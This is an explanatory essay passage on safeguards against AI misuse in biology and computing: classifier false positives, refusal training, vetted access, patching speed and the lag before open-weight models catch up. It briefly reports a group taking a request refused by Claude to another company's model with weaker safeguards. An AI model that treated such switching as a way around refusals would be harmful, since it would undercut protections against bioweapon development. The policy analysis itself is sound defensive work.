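Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train models to refuse, run classifiers, and watch accounts for suspicious patterns over time. The Frontier Model Forum describes where each tends to fail. Filtering the data also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a model may infer some of the missing material from what remains. Refusal training changes how a model behaves but leaves its knowledge in place. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some legitimate ones.

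Wrongly blocked requests are a burden of defence that no budget shows. Suppose that one in 100,000 biology conversations is malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of the malicious ones and 1% of the rest. In 10 million conversations, it would block 95 of the 100 malicious ones and about 100,000 legitimate ones, or more than 1,000 for each malicious one blocked. A developer can block fewer legitimate conversations by making the classifier less strict, but it will then miss more attackers.

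A safeguard on one model protects people only if other models have one too. When Claude refused to help with the chikungunya application, the group sent the request to another company's model with weaker safeguards, according to Gounder. Anthropic didn't say whether that model answered.

Vetted access is meant to spare legitimate scientists some of the strict limits that apply to the public. The developer lifts those limits for users whose identity, institution and purpose it has checked, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind-6. The Microsoft-led team similarly published its main findings but left the sensitive details with a non-profit, which decides who may see them.

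Vetting works well against strangers with no scientific background but badly against insiders. Bruce Ivins, the army scientist in the anthrax case, would have passed almost any check of credentials. Vetting can also miss stolen identities and real institutions with undeclared military aims. It can also be unfair, because a good scientist at a little-known university may find it harder to prove that the work is legitimate than a bad one at a famous institute. Logging what vetted users do could help with some of these problems, because an insider who passes the first check may still behave strangely later.

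### Patching with AI

AI helps defenders most where the same organisation can find a flaw, fix it and send out the update. A browser company can do this within days, and most users get the new version automatically. The owner of a hospital scanner or a water pump may have to wait for the manufacturer's fix, arrange a shutdown and test the equipment again, and some manufacturers no longer exist.

When a fix is published, attackers also learn that there was a flaw and roughly where it was. If AI cuts the time they need to exploit it from weeks to hours, every user who waits a week to update is in more danger than before. Faster discovery can therefore make organisations that are slow to update less safe, even if defenders find every flaw first. Spending on installing updates and replacing old equipment may now do more good than spending on finding more flaws.

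Bengio and colleagues note that attackers and defenders can both use a tool for finding flaws. This is a reason to give it to defenders first, though it is unclear how long they can keep it to themselves.

### The time before open-weight models catch up

Safeguards and vetting on a closed model work only until an open-weight model has the same capability. Until then, relatively few people have that capability, and defenders have time to prepare.

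Estimates of the lag differ. A 2026 paper by Zhang on threat actors cites six months to a year. In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI put the average at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Such an index can hide large differences between subjects. On SecureBio's biology tests, the best open-weight scores reported in November 2026 had passed GPT-5.5's April score in general molecular biology, but not on dangerous pathogens or rare expert knowledge. This suggests that open-weight models trail GPT-5.5 by around seven months in general molecular biology and somewhat more in the other two subjects.

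These numbers may not hold. A developer could release the weights of a leading model tomorrow, or a thief could steal them. Test scores may also make open models look closer to the leading ones than they are in long, difficult projects. But a model that only a few companies can afford this year may be within reach of many more later, because better training methods spread capabilities. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) studies this effect.

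The case that defenders can use the interval before a new model's abilities become widely available is strongest in computing. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public and gave it to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain important software, along with up to $100 million in free use. These organisations could look for flaws in their own code before most attackers had a comparable tool. If an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview six months later, attackers could not use the flaws fixed by then against updated computers. DNA suppliers can likewise test their screening software against designs from the newest models and update it before those models become widely available.

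Others think biological defences take too long to develop for this to work. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that cures for an engineered pathogen would come later than the pathogen, and that the disease would multiply in the meantime. If 100 people have a disease and the number doubles every week, more than 800,000 have it after 13 weeks. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Eleven months was a record, but it is longer than most estimates of the open-weight lag, and most of the world waited much longer for a dose.

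A better AI model may not make up for the delay. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. SecureBio agrees in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* and adds that biological capabilities are harder to observe and measure than hacking skills, so companies might not know that the interval had started. SecureBio also fears that the response would be improvised, because governments and developers have few established ways to decide what to do when a model becomes dangerous.

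AI could speed up some of the defensive work. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a target protein by 40%. Savings like that could help both vaccine makers and attackers. But a cheaper protein doesn't shorten the weeks doctors must wait to see whether a vaccine protects volunteers, and factories still have to produce billions of doses.

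The objection is convincing for vaccines that nobody can start designing until they know the disease. It is weaker for defences that work against many diseases, which governments can start on before a dangerous model exists. Governments can stockpile masks, laboratories can monitor sewage for unfamiliar viruses, and owners can improve the air in their buildings. A national programme to improve old buildings would still take years, far longer than any estimate of the lag, so a government that waited for a clear warning from a closed model would be too late.

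According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report from August 2026 described AI-enabled biological weapons as potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists, health services and technology companies develop suitable safeguards. The report set out nine strategies for different kinds of attacker. Six months to a year is enough to do much of the work on software and DNA screening, provided the people responsible get early access. Stockpiles, surveillance and cleaner air take longer than the lag allows, so the spending of $31.1 billion a year would have to start well before anyone could show that a model had crossed a threshold.
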